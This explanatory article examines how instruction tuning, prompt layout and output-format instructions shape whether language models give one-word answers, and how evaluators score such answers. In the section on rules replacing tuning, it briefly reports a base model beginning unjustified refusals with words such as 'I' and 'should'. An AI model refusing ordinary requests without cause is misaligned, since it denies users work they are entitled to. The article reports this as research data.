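# One-word answers from language models: the effects of instruction tuning and output-format instructions

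## Base models, instruction tuning and the one-word answer

A language model is a computer program that calculates which words or parts of words are likely to come next in a passage. It can write a reply of any length by adding one of these to the passage and repeating the calculation. People who test these models, or who use them to sort and label material, often want a one-word reply, such as a category, a name, or yes or no. Whether they get one, and how reliable it is as evidence, depends on how the developers trained the model and how the evaluator words the request and interprets the reply.

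### How a model produces a word

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers without a technical background, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step the model gives every token a probability. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a special end-of-sequence token or the reply reaches a length limit.

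Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 10% comes up about one time in ten. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power of 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. As a simplified example, suppose that only three words could follow a request to name a tree.

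| Temperature | oak | pine | elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Greedy decoding, which evaluators usually request by setting the temperature to 0, would give "oak" every time. At temperature 1, the model gives "elm" once in ten requests, so an evaluator who asked only once and got "elm" would learn little about the model's usual answer.

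Evaluators cannot always control temperature. Setting it now returns an error in Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. The earlier Claude Sonnet 5 accepts the setting, but it has no effect, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) surveyed one-word answers from 105 models and found that the answers from 47 models varied as much at a requested temperature of 0 as at 1.

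To give a one-word reply, the model must also stop after the word, which it does by picking the end-of-sequence token. The probability of getting only "oak" is the probability of "oak" multiplied by the probability that the end-of-sequence token comes next. If those probabilities are 60% and 95%, the model answers with just "oak" 57% of the time. If the end-of-sequence probability is 2% instead, it does so about 1% of the time. Two models can therefore rank trees in the same order and still give one-word answers at very different rates.

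### From base model to tuned model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text, typically trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. It continues any text it receives, including a request. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) gave several base models a story about an overworked student called Clara and asked for a creative solution to her problem. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B added another question, about how Clara could decide what to do, and offered no solution.

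Instruction tuning, in the broad sense, is all the further training that makes a base model answer requests. Some texts, including the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026), use the term only for training on examples. Instruction tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect requests, pair each with the reply they want, and train the model to predict those replies token by token. Barolo notes that InstructGPT, an early tuned model, needed only about 13,000 such examples from human writers, whereas developers now often use millions.

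Instruction-tuning examples show a model where to stop as well as what to write. In a sample from Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation, a question about whether the moon or the sun is bigger gets the reply "The sun.", followed immediately by an end marker. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) measures the effect in models that fill gaps in computer code. The whole output had to match the reference, so a base model that wrote the right line and then kept going scored zero. Cutting the output to the right number of lines raised the scores of two base models by about 6 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the same cut added less than one point because the models were already stopping on their own.

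SFT shows the model good replies but does not teach it which of two acceptable replies people prefer. Preference training teaches this through comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several replies to the same request, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. *Position* (2025) describes both methods as widening the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies.

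Many developers add another round of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, in large part because of this kind of training.

The developers of Olmo 3, a model family, publish their training data and intermediate versions, so the scale of each step can be seen. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model was trained on about 2.2 million examples in supervised fine-tuning and about 260,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning. Some of this data is for teaching the model to follow instructions exactly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 136,833 fine-tuning examples under "Precise IF" (precise instruction following).

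A tuned model still works by continuing text, so the software has to mark where the request ends and the reply begins. It does this with a chat template, which turns a conversation into one long sequence of tokens, with special markers around each message and, in most models, a marker at the end that opens the reply. Hugging Face warns that without that last marker, a model may continue the user's message. The markers differ between models, even between two tuned from the same base, and using the wrong ones makes performance much worse. Evaluators therefore need to turn the template on when they test a tuned model. *Chat Templates*, in the manual for the common testing program lm-evaluation-harness, covers this option.

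The template can also give misleading results. When Cheng and colleagues used it with unfinished sentences, tuned models often commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted instead of completing the sentence.

### One request, three replies

The table follows a single request through these differences. The replies are illustrations, not recorded outputs.

| What the model receives | Illustrative reply |
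|---|---|
| Base model, raw text: "Name a tree." | "Name a flower. Name two animals that live in a forest. Check your answers with a partner." |
| Tuned model, chat template: "Name a tree." | "Oak! Oaks are hardwood trees known for their acorns and long lives. Would you like some more examples?" |
| Tuned model, chat template: "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." | "Oak" |

The base model's reply is a reasonable guess at how a school worksheet continues, and does not show that the model lacks the word "oak". The tuned model answers in both of the other rows. The output-format instruction (the part of a prompt that sets the shape of the reply) removes only the sentence of description and the offer of more here, but in practice it can also change which answer comes first.

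### Ways to get a short answer

Asking is the simplest method, and nothing enforces it. It relies on the model having learned to follow instructions about form.

An evaluator can also use examples to get a one-word answer. In the prompt "Name a bird: robin. Name a fruit: apple. Name a tree:", the pattern makes a single word the likely continuation. This can work even on a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The base model will probably continue the list after answering, but the evaluator can prevent this by setting the software to stop at a chosen character, such as the full stop.

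A third option is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it. The supplied text is called a prefill or answer stem. If the reply already starts with "The tree is", the model is unlikely to open with a greeting or a restatement of the question. Prefilling doesn't control how the reply ends, so the model may still continue with "oak, which is common in Europe". Developers also use prefilling for other purposes. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how the template for the Qwen-3 models switches off written reasoning by placing an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply. Anthropic used to recommend prefilling to skip preambles and enforce formats, but its newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5, reject a prefilled reply with an error.

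Constrained decoding is a stricter method that sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero as the model writes, and rescales the rest. If the permitted answers in the earlier example were only "pine" and "elm", their 30% and 10% would become 75% and 25%, and "oak", the model's most probable word, could not appear. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* presents constrained decoding as a guarantee that replies match a specified structure, which careful prompting cannot give. The guarantee covers only form, so a model restricted to a list of labels will return one of them even if none fits, unless the evaluator has put "none" on the list.

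None of these methods alone ensures that the visible word is all the model wrote. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasons by default, and the service omits the reasoning text from the response, so a one-word answer may follow a long hidden passage.

### Why evaluators want one word

An evaluator can score one-word replies by exact match with the reference answer, without needing a human judge or a second model to interpret a paragraph. The replies still need a little cleaning so that "Oak." and "oak" count as the same answer. Parikh also merged plurals with singulars and reconciled variant spellings.

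One-word answers also prevent a wordy style from affecting the score. In a pilot, Parikh used a measure of difference in meaning to compare free-form answers, and ernie-4.5 was the clearest outlier. On inspection, the difference came from the length and formatting of its answers. When limited to one word, its answers were more conventional than those of most other models.

### Five properties of an answer

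Such a score is easy to over-interpret, because a one-word answer can be good or bad in several unrelated ways. The table lists five properties of a good answer, each with a case where the answer lacks only that property.

| Property | Question | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Right form | Does the reply have the shape the request demanded? | Told to name a color in one word, a model replies "A common color is blue." |
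| Correctness | Is the answer true, or a real member of the category? | Every model replies "two", every time, when asked how many r's there are in "strawberry". |
| Agreement | Do other models give the same answer? | A model names gouda as a cheese in eight runs out of eight, while the others favour cheddar. |
| Consistency | Does the answer stay the same when the evaluator repeats, rewords or reorders the question? | A model names diamond, then sapphire, then ruby as a gemstone, all of them common answers among other models. |
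| Validity | Does the answer measure what the evaluator means to measure? | An evaluator wants to know which painter comes first to a model, demands one word, and gets "Picasso". |

The blue, gouda and Picasso cases come from Parikh's survey, and the other two are illustrations. "Picasso" is a correct answer in the right form, and it was the most common answer when the request demanded a single word. Without that demand, the models most often named Vincent van Gogh first. The one-word rule favours painters known by one name, so the result partly reflects how people write painters' names.

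Real failures are often less clear-cut. One model in the survey gave "barometer" as a type of weather, which is wrong, and no other model gave that answer.

Evaluators also disagree about what counts as the right form. Parikh's procedure keeps the last word of a reply, so "A common color is blue." is recorded as "blue". Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) are much stricter in *Thinking Inertia*, where a reply passes only if it contains the answer and no other substantive text. For the sum 42+79, "121" passes, but a reply that opens with a stock phrase or works through the addition fails, even if it ends in 121. The share of replies that pass is the model's answer-only compliance.

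Lei and colleagues gave five models, with their reasoning modes switched off, a strict instruction to output only the answer to open-ended questions. Average compliance rose from near zero to roughly 40%, but average accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

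## How base models respond to a request

Because a base model treats a request as text to continue, its output depends on where such a sentence usually appears. If "Name a tree." looks like part of a quiz with printed answers rather than a worksheet, the next word could well be "Oak". A base model can therefore fail to answer a question that it would answer correctly with a different prompt. Evaluators have developed several ways to distinguish this failure from a real gap in the model's knowledge.

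### Completion traps

Cheng and colleagues use the term "completion traps" for cases where a base model extends the prompt as unfinished text, or stops because the text looks complete. They tested the base and tuned versions of three models on four tasks, with 100 prompts per task and 100 replies to each prompt. All three base models failed on the request about Clara, the overworked student, but in different ways. Llama-3.1-8B added another question. Gemma-3-12B extended the task description with exam-style marking rules, under which there would be "partial credit for good ideas" and creativity would count. Qwen3-8B wrote a sentence introducing an approach to "entice donors" but stopped at the colon, before giving any approach.

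Some coding prompts ended with the three backticks that close a block of code, and base models frequently returned nothing in response. Cheng and colleagues think the backticks worked as an end-of-document signal, because documents in the training data often end there. They removed the backticks so that the models would write the code. Otherwise, the empty responses would have looked like an inability to program.

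### Answering and then carrying on

A base model can also give the right answer and keep writing. In their paper on *BOSE*, a method for testing base models, Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025) note that these models tend to continue into another question. Such a reply fails an exact-match test, and it can also cause a program that takes the last number as the answer to record the wrong one. From "The final answer is 15. Problem: A bus carries 42 passengers", the program would record 42.

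Base models rarely run on until they are cut off. Cheng and colleagues capped every reply at 4,000 tokens. Depending on the model and task, between 0.05% and 4.3% of base-model replies reached that limit, compared with at most 0.12% for the tuned versions. The usual problem is that a base model stops in the wrong place, often too early. The tuned models, by comparison, generally wrote longer replies.

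### One answer, several wordings

Even when a base model answers, its most probable word may not express its most probable answer. The following invented figures show the probabilities a model might give to the next word after "The usual living-room seat for three people is a".

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| bench | 31% |
| sofa | 28% |
| couch | 25% |
| settee | 2% |
| all other words | 14% |

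"Sofa", "couch" and "settee" name the same thing and together have 55% of the probability. "Bench" is still the most likely single word, so greedy decoding returns the wrong answer. The problem gets worse if the evaluator compares only two listed options, "settee" and "bench", because "bench" has a probability of 31% and "settee" has 2%.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples asks for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with the rare wording "U.S. of A.", "Canada" received the higher probability, although the options still meant the same thing.

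Their correction divides the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". If "settee" has a probability of 0.01% after the neutral phrase and "bench" has 0.5%, the question has made "settee" 200 times more likely and "bench" 62 times more likely, so "settee" gets the higher score. The correction removes the advantage that common words have in any context.

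This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible ending for a short passage, accuracy fell from 58% to 54%.

A rise in accuracy does not prove that competing wordings caused the original errors. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for whether they could have. If the probability that falls outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition cannot have changed the result. In the paper's example, "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" has 35%, which leaves 10% for everything else. Even if all of that 10% belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would reach only 45%. In the furniture example, 67% falls outside the two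 listed options and the gap between them is 29 points, so competition could have changed the result.

Listing the options in the prompt makes a model more likely to answer with one of them. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Showing the options without the question raised their total probability from 0% to an average of 67%. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 points more but increased accuracy by about 12 points. The list mostly made the models favor words that could serve as answers, while the question did more to help them pick the right one.

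Two of the three base models that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, were most accurate when the prompt did not show the options. The researchers therefore advised evaluators to hide the options from base models and correct the probabilities with a method like Holtzman's, but to show lettered options to tuned models and leave the probabilities uncorrected.

### Worked examples in the prompt

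When evaluators want a base model to write its own answer, they usually put solved examples in the prompt, a technique known as few-shot prompting. Luan and colleagues format each example as the label "Problem:" followed by the question, then "Solution:" followed by the reasoning and a sentence giving the final answer. The last problem has an empty solution for the model to fill in. Because the model tends to keep writing after it has answered, the software stops it as soon as it writes "Problem:" again.

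They compared this layout with the kind of instruction evaluators give tuned models, which tells the model it is an expert and asks it to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The table gives the average accuracy of three base models on five mathematics tests and one logic test.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 4.5% | 6.5% | 58.5% |
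| Instruction and examples | 12.1% | 12.9% | 36.0% |
| Labels only | 15.8% | 25.6% | 46.4% |
| Labels and examples | 36.9% | 49.2% | 60.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B scored eight times as high with labels and examples as with the instruction. Some of the improvement probably came from the reasoning in the examples, which shows how to solve similar problems. But examples without the labels raised the score only to 12.1%, so the labels mattered too. Qwen2.5-72B needed much less help, and adding examples to the instruction lowered its score considerably.

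Correct answers in the wrong format, which the scoring program missed, explain only part of the low scores. To check for such answers, Luan and colleagues had another language model judge the replies. On CMath, a set of Chinese primary-school problems, the judge raised the score for the instruction prompt only from 20.6% to 22.7%. The prompt with labels and examples scored about 53% with either method. Most of the missing answers were therefore not in the replies. Formatting mattered more on CollegeMath, where the judge raised the instruction score from 2.9% to 9.9%, but this was still far below the 24.4% that the judge gave to the replies with labels and examples.

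A poor prompt can also hide which of several base models is best. Luan and colleagues ranked six Llama base models by score and compared that ranking with the ranking of their tuned versions, using Kendall's rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones). The average correlation was 0.41 with the instruction prompt and 0.78 with labels and examples. For 16 versions of their own models, saved at different points in training, the average correlation rose only from 0.07 to 0.26, so even a good prompt only weakly predicted which version would do best after tuning.

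### Cloze scoring and lettered options

If the possible answers are known in advance, the model does not have to write anything. In cloze scoring, the evaluator adds each candidate answer to the question and calculates the probability the model assigns to the resulting text. For example, the evaluator might compare the probabilities of "The capital of China is Beijing" and "The capital of China is Shanghai". The method suits base models because it relies only on what they learned in training, which is to assign probabilities to text. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models and gives tuned models a written prompt instead.

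Cloze scoring needs an adjustment for length. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 20% and 50% has a total probability of 10%. A five-token answer with 60% for every token has a total of about 8%, so it ranks lower even though its tokens are more probable on average. Length normalisation averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which ranks answers by the geometric mean of those probabilities. The mean is about 32% for the short answer and 60% for the long one, so the long answer ranks higher.

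The alternative is to list the options as A, B, C and D and compare the probabilities of the letters. Letters have the same length and no synonyms, which removes both problems. The model does have to connect each letter with the answer beside it, and some base models cannot do this. (Tuned models can have a different difficulty, because their first token may begin a preamble instead of giving a letter.)

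*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 22 models, 11 base and 11 tuned. Without worked examples, letters did much better on tests of knowledge and science. Average accuracy on MMLU was 64% with letters and 40% with cloze scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, it was 78% with letters and 42% with cloze scoring. Cloze scoring did better when the task was to continue a passage, with 71% on HellaSwag against 34% for letters.

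Averaging across all 22 models obscures how differently base and tuned models behave. The next table shows results for four of them on HellaSwag, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Letters, no examples | Letters, one example | Letters, ten examples | Cloze, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 25.1% | 25.5% | 25.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 25.2% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 78.5% |
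| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 25.2% | 74.6% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, tuned | 86.3% | 93.2% | 93.8% | 80.7% |

The base version of Mistral-Small-24B already contained most of the knowledge needed to choose how passages end, but it failed to express that knowledge as a letter. With letters and no examples, its answers show no sign of the knowledge. A single example raises its score to 75%, and one example cannot have taught it that much about everyday events. Its cloze score is also almost the same as that of the tuned version. Ten examples did not help Llama-3.2-1B to use letters for this task, but its cloze score is far above chance, so it too contained more knowledge than its lettered score suggests.

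On other tests, the base version of Mistral-Small-24B can answer with letters without seeing any examples. It scored 93% this way on ARC-Challenge, compared with 48% under cloze scoring. Lee and colleagues suggest that the best format depends on how similar tasks appeared in the training data. School science questions often come with lettered options, while stories rarely come with lettered endings. These results also limit the advice from Wiegreffe and colleagues to hide the options from base models, which was based on experiments with three older models. On knowledge questions, hiding the options would seriously underestimate many newer models.

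Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier to choose the better format for each question, and reported average gains of 6 to 7 points on the tests that favour cloze scoring. Those gains are hard to interpret because the classifier's input included the position of the correct answer. If a model nearly always picks A when the options are lettered, the classifier can choose the lettered format whenever the correct answer is A, and the model can get the question right without understanding it.

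### Do base models beat tuned models at mathematics?

Base models know more than their replies to plain requests suggest, so some researchers have asked whether tuning improves problem-solving at all. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations. On GSM8K with no worked examples, the base version scored higher than the tuned one for seven of the eight models in the paper's detailed results. The base version of Llama3-70B scored 91% and the tuned version 58%. For Kimi-K2, a much larger model, the scores were 99% and 68%.

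These scores are pass@20, which counts a question as solved if any of 20 attempts is correct. They show whether a model can reach the answer, but an evaluator who asks only once may get a wrong answer even to a question counted as solved.

The two kinds of model also made their 20 attempts in different ways. For the base models, the software took the 20 most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily, which guaranteed 20 different openings. The tuned models sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. At that setting, a token with half the probability of the leading one comes up about once in a million draws. Many of the tuned models' attempts were therefore probably nearly identical, which gave them far fewer distinct chances.

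The study also used different methods to extract answers from the base and tuned models. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, extracted the first final answer from each base-model reply and ignored any questions that followed, so base models were not penalized for failing to stop. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, and software repaired replies with faulty punctuation. The comparison therefore reflects differences in sampling, format and extraction as well as tuning. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the base models' sampling method on the tuned models.

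Adding eight worked examples to the prompt removed most of the difference between base and tuned models on GSM8K. The tuned version of Llama3-70B rose from 58% to 92%, while the base version scored 95%. The base model scored higher in four of the eight pairs, and the tuned model in the other four. The tuned models could evidently solve most of these problems, so their low scores without examples were partly another case of a prompt failing to bring out an ability the model had.

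The results on MedCalc were more favourable to the base models, which outscored the tuned versions in six of the eight comparisons without examples and seven of the eight with one example. With one example, the base version of Kimi-K2 scored 89% and the tuned version 75%. Tuning may have weakened some abilities outside ordinary mathematics, but the base models had the same sampling advantage here, so checking this would require a test with equal conditions.

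## What instruction tuning changes in the form of a reply

A base model can fail to give an answer that it learned in training. Instruction tuning fixes this largely by changing the form of the reply. A tuned model responds to its input as a request, opens in one of a few standard ways, and stops when the reply is complete. It also tends to write full sentences, even when an evaluator would prefer one word.

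### What the training examples teach

In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token of a document, including any questions in it. In supervised fine-tuning, as *Position* points out, only the tokens of the reply count toward the error that training reduces. Fine-tuning therefore gives the model plenty of practice at starting and ending a reply, but does not encourage it to write more questions.

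A model can make little use of the chat-format markers that separate request from reply if it has not been trained on them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) had to use plain-text prompts for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B because the model produced gibberish when prompted in the chat format.

Tuning may not need to teach the model which reply belongs to which request. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the base model Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 replies with the requests left blank. Another language model then judged it against a version trained on the same replies with their requests included. The model trained only on replies won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untuned base model won 2.4%.

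The base model could already match requests with replies. It assigned a higher probability to the right reply than to a reply written for another request 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned version (77.4%). But it gave both replies too little probability to generate either. Llama-2's pretraining data may have included instruction examples, which would make the result less surprising, but the researchers got almost the same win rate, 43.7%, with an OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included any.

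Earlier research, summarised in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), found that tuning mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic words, such as transitions, while the knowledge comes from the base model. Some changes go beyond style. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the rate of the word "philosophy" in replies to introspective questions rose from under 9% in the base model to 34% in the tuned one. The two models received differently formatted prompts, which may account for part of the difference.

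### Fewer choices at each step

Tuning also leaves a model with fewer plausible ways to continue a text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this in *LLM Probability Concentration* with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step.

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a single step, multiply each token's probability by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. The branching factor is e raised to that power. For a whole reply, average the entropy over all the steps first:

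branching factor = exp(total entropy of the reply ÷ number of tokens)

The table gives the value for some simple cases, including the earlier example of naming a tree.

| Probabilities of the next token | Branching factor |
|---|---|
| One certain token | 1 |
| Two tokens, 96% and 4% | 1.2 |
| Oak 60%, pine 30%, elm 10% | 2.5 |
| Twelve tokens, equally likely | 12 |

In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, the tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than the base models did. The difference was largest at the start of the reply, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to about 1.2. At 12, a model is as uncertain as if it had 12 equally likely tokens to choose from, and at 1.2, as if one token had 96% of the probability and another had the rest.

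Those figures are averages over many prompts. Yang and colleagues also kept only enough of the most likely tokens at each step to reach 90% of the probability. A step with an actual 96/4 split would keep only one token, so an average of 1.2 probably comes from many steps with one remaining token and a few with several.

The size of the drop depends on the task and the model. It was largest for prompts made of random characters and smallest for the OLMo-2 models. On science and mathematics questions with five worked examples in the prompt and a temperature of 0.6, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a branching factor of 1.35 and the tuned version 1.31. The low temperature reduces both values. The worked examples probably do too, because they show the base model what kind of text to write.

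Instruction tuning leaves a model fewer choices, so sampling settings should matter less. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped dropping unlikely tokens, the base version of Llama-3-70B fell from 78% to 63.5% on those questions, while the tuned version fell by less than three points. The smaller tuned model, however, fell from 63% to 50.5%.

### Why one-word answers are most affected

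Some narrowing happens without tuning. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor usually falls as the reply gets longer, even after a prompt of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. A base model's branching factor is therefore usually highest at the start of its reply, which is also where tuning reduces it the most.

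A one-word answer such as "oak" lies entirely within this region. It takes one or a few tokens, plus the token that ends the reply. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor in blocks of five tokens, so the whole answer would usually fit in the first block.

A model with a branching factor of 1.2 at the start of its reply may still name different trees. If every reply opens with "Sure! One example is", the first tokens are predictable whichever tree follows. An instruction to reply with one word removes this opening, so the model starts with the tree. Yang and colleagues measured replies to other kinds of prompts, such as requests for stories and news articles, so their figures do not measure whether models converge on the same word.

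One experiment tested whether a few words in the style of a tuned model are enough to narrow a base model's choices. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of each reply, but whenever its most probable token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word instead. Most of these substitutions came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. The drop was slower on MMLU.

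Yang and colleagues conclude that base models already contain these predictable paths, and that tuning mainly steers the models onto them with words such as "Sure". The smaller model's general ability probably doesn't explain the drop, since it was the weaker of the two. However, the substitutions happened exactly where the base model was unsure, so some of the drop may come from the procedure. Giving every base model the same fixed opening would separate the two effects better.

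It is less clear which stage of tuning causes most of the narrowing. When the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model wrote stories, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training reduced it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, preference training had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% from fine-tuning.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether a model's answers follow a set of target probabilities. In the OLMo-2 family, the answers moved further from the target at every stage of tuning. More pretraining on text without instructions did not have this effect on a Qwen2.5 model. The base models were already unreliable, and all of them failed when the target had five possible answers.

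### Three rules in place of tuning

If tuning changes form more than knowledge, a few simple adjustments to a base model's probabilities might have some of the same effect. Hewitt and colleagues tested this in 2024 by writing three rules for Llama-2-7B, without training it further. Each rule raises or lowers a token's score. A score of s multiplies the token's probability by e^s, and the software then rescales the probabilities.

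1. The score of the end-of-sequence token rises steadily with the length of the reply. After 50 tokens its probability is about 20 times higher than it would otherwise be, and after 100 tokens about 400 times.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed change at every step. The rule lowers eight of them, including "I", "We", "should" and the angle bracket used in the chat markers. It raises seven, mostly layout marks for lists and headings, along with the exclamation mark.
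3. Any token that has already appeared in the reply has its probability cut by almost 80%.

The words "I", "We" and "should" are on the list because the base model often used them to begin an unjustified refusal.

With all three rules, the base model's win rate against the tuned version rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. It fell to 10.4% without the end-token rule, 14.3% without the repetition penalty, and 16.3% without the fixed changes. Much of the base model's failure therefore came from a few tendencies, such as starting the wrong kind of text and not stopping.

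The model still lost about three in four comparisons, and some of its replies looked like answers but didn't address the question. When asked how the US states got their names, it described the country's size, population and early European settlers. It did much better when asked to explain kickball.

The rules also cannot explain how a model comes to follow an instruction to answer in one word. They are the same for every request, so they cannot make a recipe long and the answer to a sum short. After a single token, the first rule has raised the probability of stopping by only about 6%. A model that stops after "Oak" when asked for one word, but writes a paragraph when asked for an explanation, must have some way to match the length of its reply to the request.

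One study found that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good reply. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which of the other moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

### Full sentences by default, short answers on request

A tuned model learns its usual style from the replies in its training data. If those are mostly explanations and conversations, the model will most likely begin with a full sentence, even when one word would do. A model can also carry a format over to tasks very different from those it was trained on. Hewitt and colleagues tuned one model only on school mathematics problems, whose solutions end with four hash signs and a number. It then answered many other kinds of requests, but often ended its replies with the same hash signs and a number.

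Training on short answers alone can make a model reply briefly even when a user asks for detail. InstructBLIP, an early model for answering questions about images, was trained on many questions with one- or two-word answers. When a user asked it whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, it replied "yes". To switch between short and long replies, a model needs examples of both and some way to tell which one a request calls for.

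An early method was to list the permitted answers in the prompt. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and used them to tune FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters. For classification tasks, they ended the prompt with the word "OPTIONS" and a list of the possible answers. A question about a film review might end with "OPTIONS: positive, negative". They added no list to tasks that called for free text.

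The list was meant to solve the problem of competing wordings for the same answer, such as "sofa" and "couch" in the earlier example or the many ways of saying yes. Training on prompts that ended with a list of options taught FLAN to answer such prompts with one of the listed items, using the wording given.

FLAN did better than the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. Versions trained without written instructions did much worse on new kinds of tasks. The main experiments did not test the list of answer options separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown. Tuning helped little when a task already looked like ordinary text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that mostly involved completing a sentence or passage.

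In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-1.5, another model that answers questions about images. They added the sentence "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to training questions with short reference answers. They blamed InstructBLIP's terse replies partly on training prompts that only labelled the question "Q" and the answer "A", without saying that the answer should be short.

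In one example, a model was asked the color of a man's shirt. Given the plain question, it replied "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." Labelling the question and answer with "Q" and "A" produced the same sentence. With an added output-format instruction, it replied "Yellow."

These three replies came from a model that had not yet been trained on the short-answer questions. It had learned to connect images with text, but its language component was Vicuna, which other developers had already tuned on conversations. At least in this case, the model had learned to follow this kind of instruction from ordinary text tuning, so the example does not show what the new training added.

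About 244,000 of the 665,000 training examples for LLaVA-1.5 had the single-word instruction, and another 66,000 had an instruction to answer with the letter of an option. In *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025), a later study that reused this data, open conversations make up only about a quarter of the image examples, and the rest have short or restricted answers. LLaVA-1.5 could still give a long explanation when a user asked for one.

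The instruction accounted for only part of the improvement in scores. Liu and colleagues added the short-answer data and the instruction in separate steps. On MME, a test of yes-or-no questions about images, the data raised the score from 810 to 1,197, and the instruction then raised it to 1,324. On a test of open conversation about images, adding the instruction lowered the score from 27.7 to 26.3.

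LLaVA-1.5 also followed some format instructions it had not seen in training. VizWiz consists of questions visually impaired people asked about photographs, some of which do not contain the information needed for an answer. Telling the model to reply "Unanswerable" in such cases raised its accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 11.1% to 67.8%.

### When a small restriction shortens the whole reply

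Tuned models can also give much shorter replies when nobody has asked for a short answer. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave seven tuned models 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. They then repeated each request with a small restriction, such as "Do not use any commas in your response." When commas were banned, Llama-3.1-8B's average reply fell from 685 tokens to 297.

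The shorter replies also contained less information. GPT-4o rated the restricted replies between 17% and 48% less comprehensive on average than the unrestricted ones, depending on the model. In a smaller check on three of the models, the restricted replies kept only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. Banning the word "the" reduced comprehensiveness about as much as banning commas.

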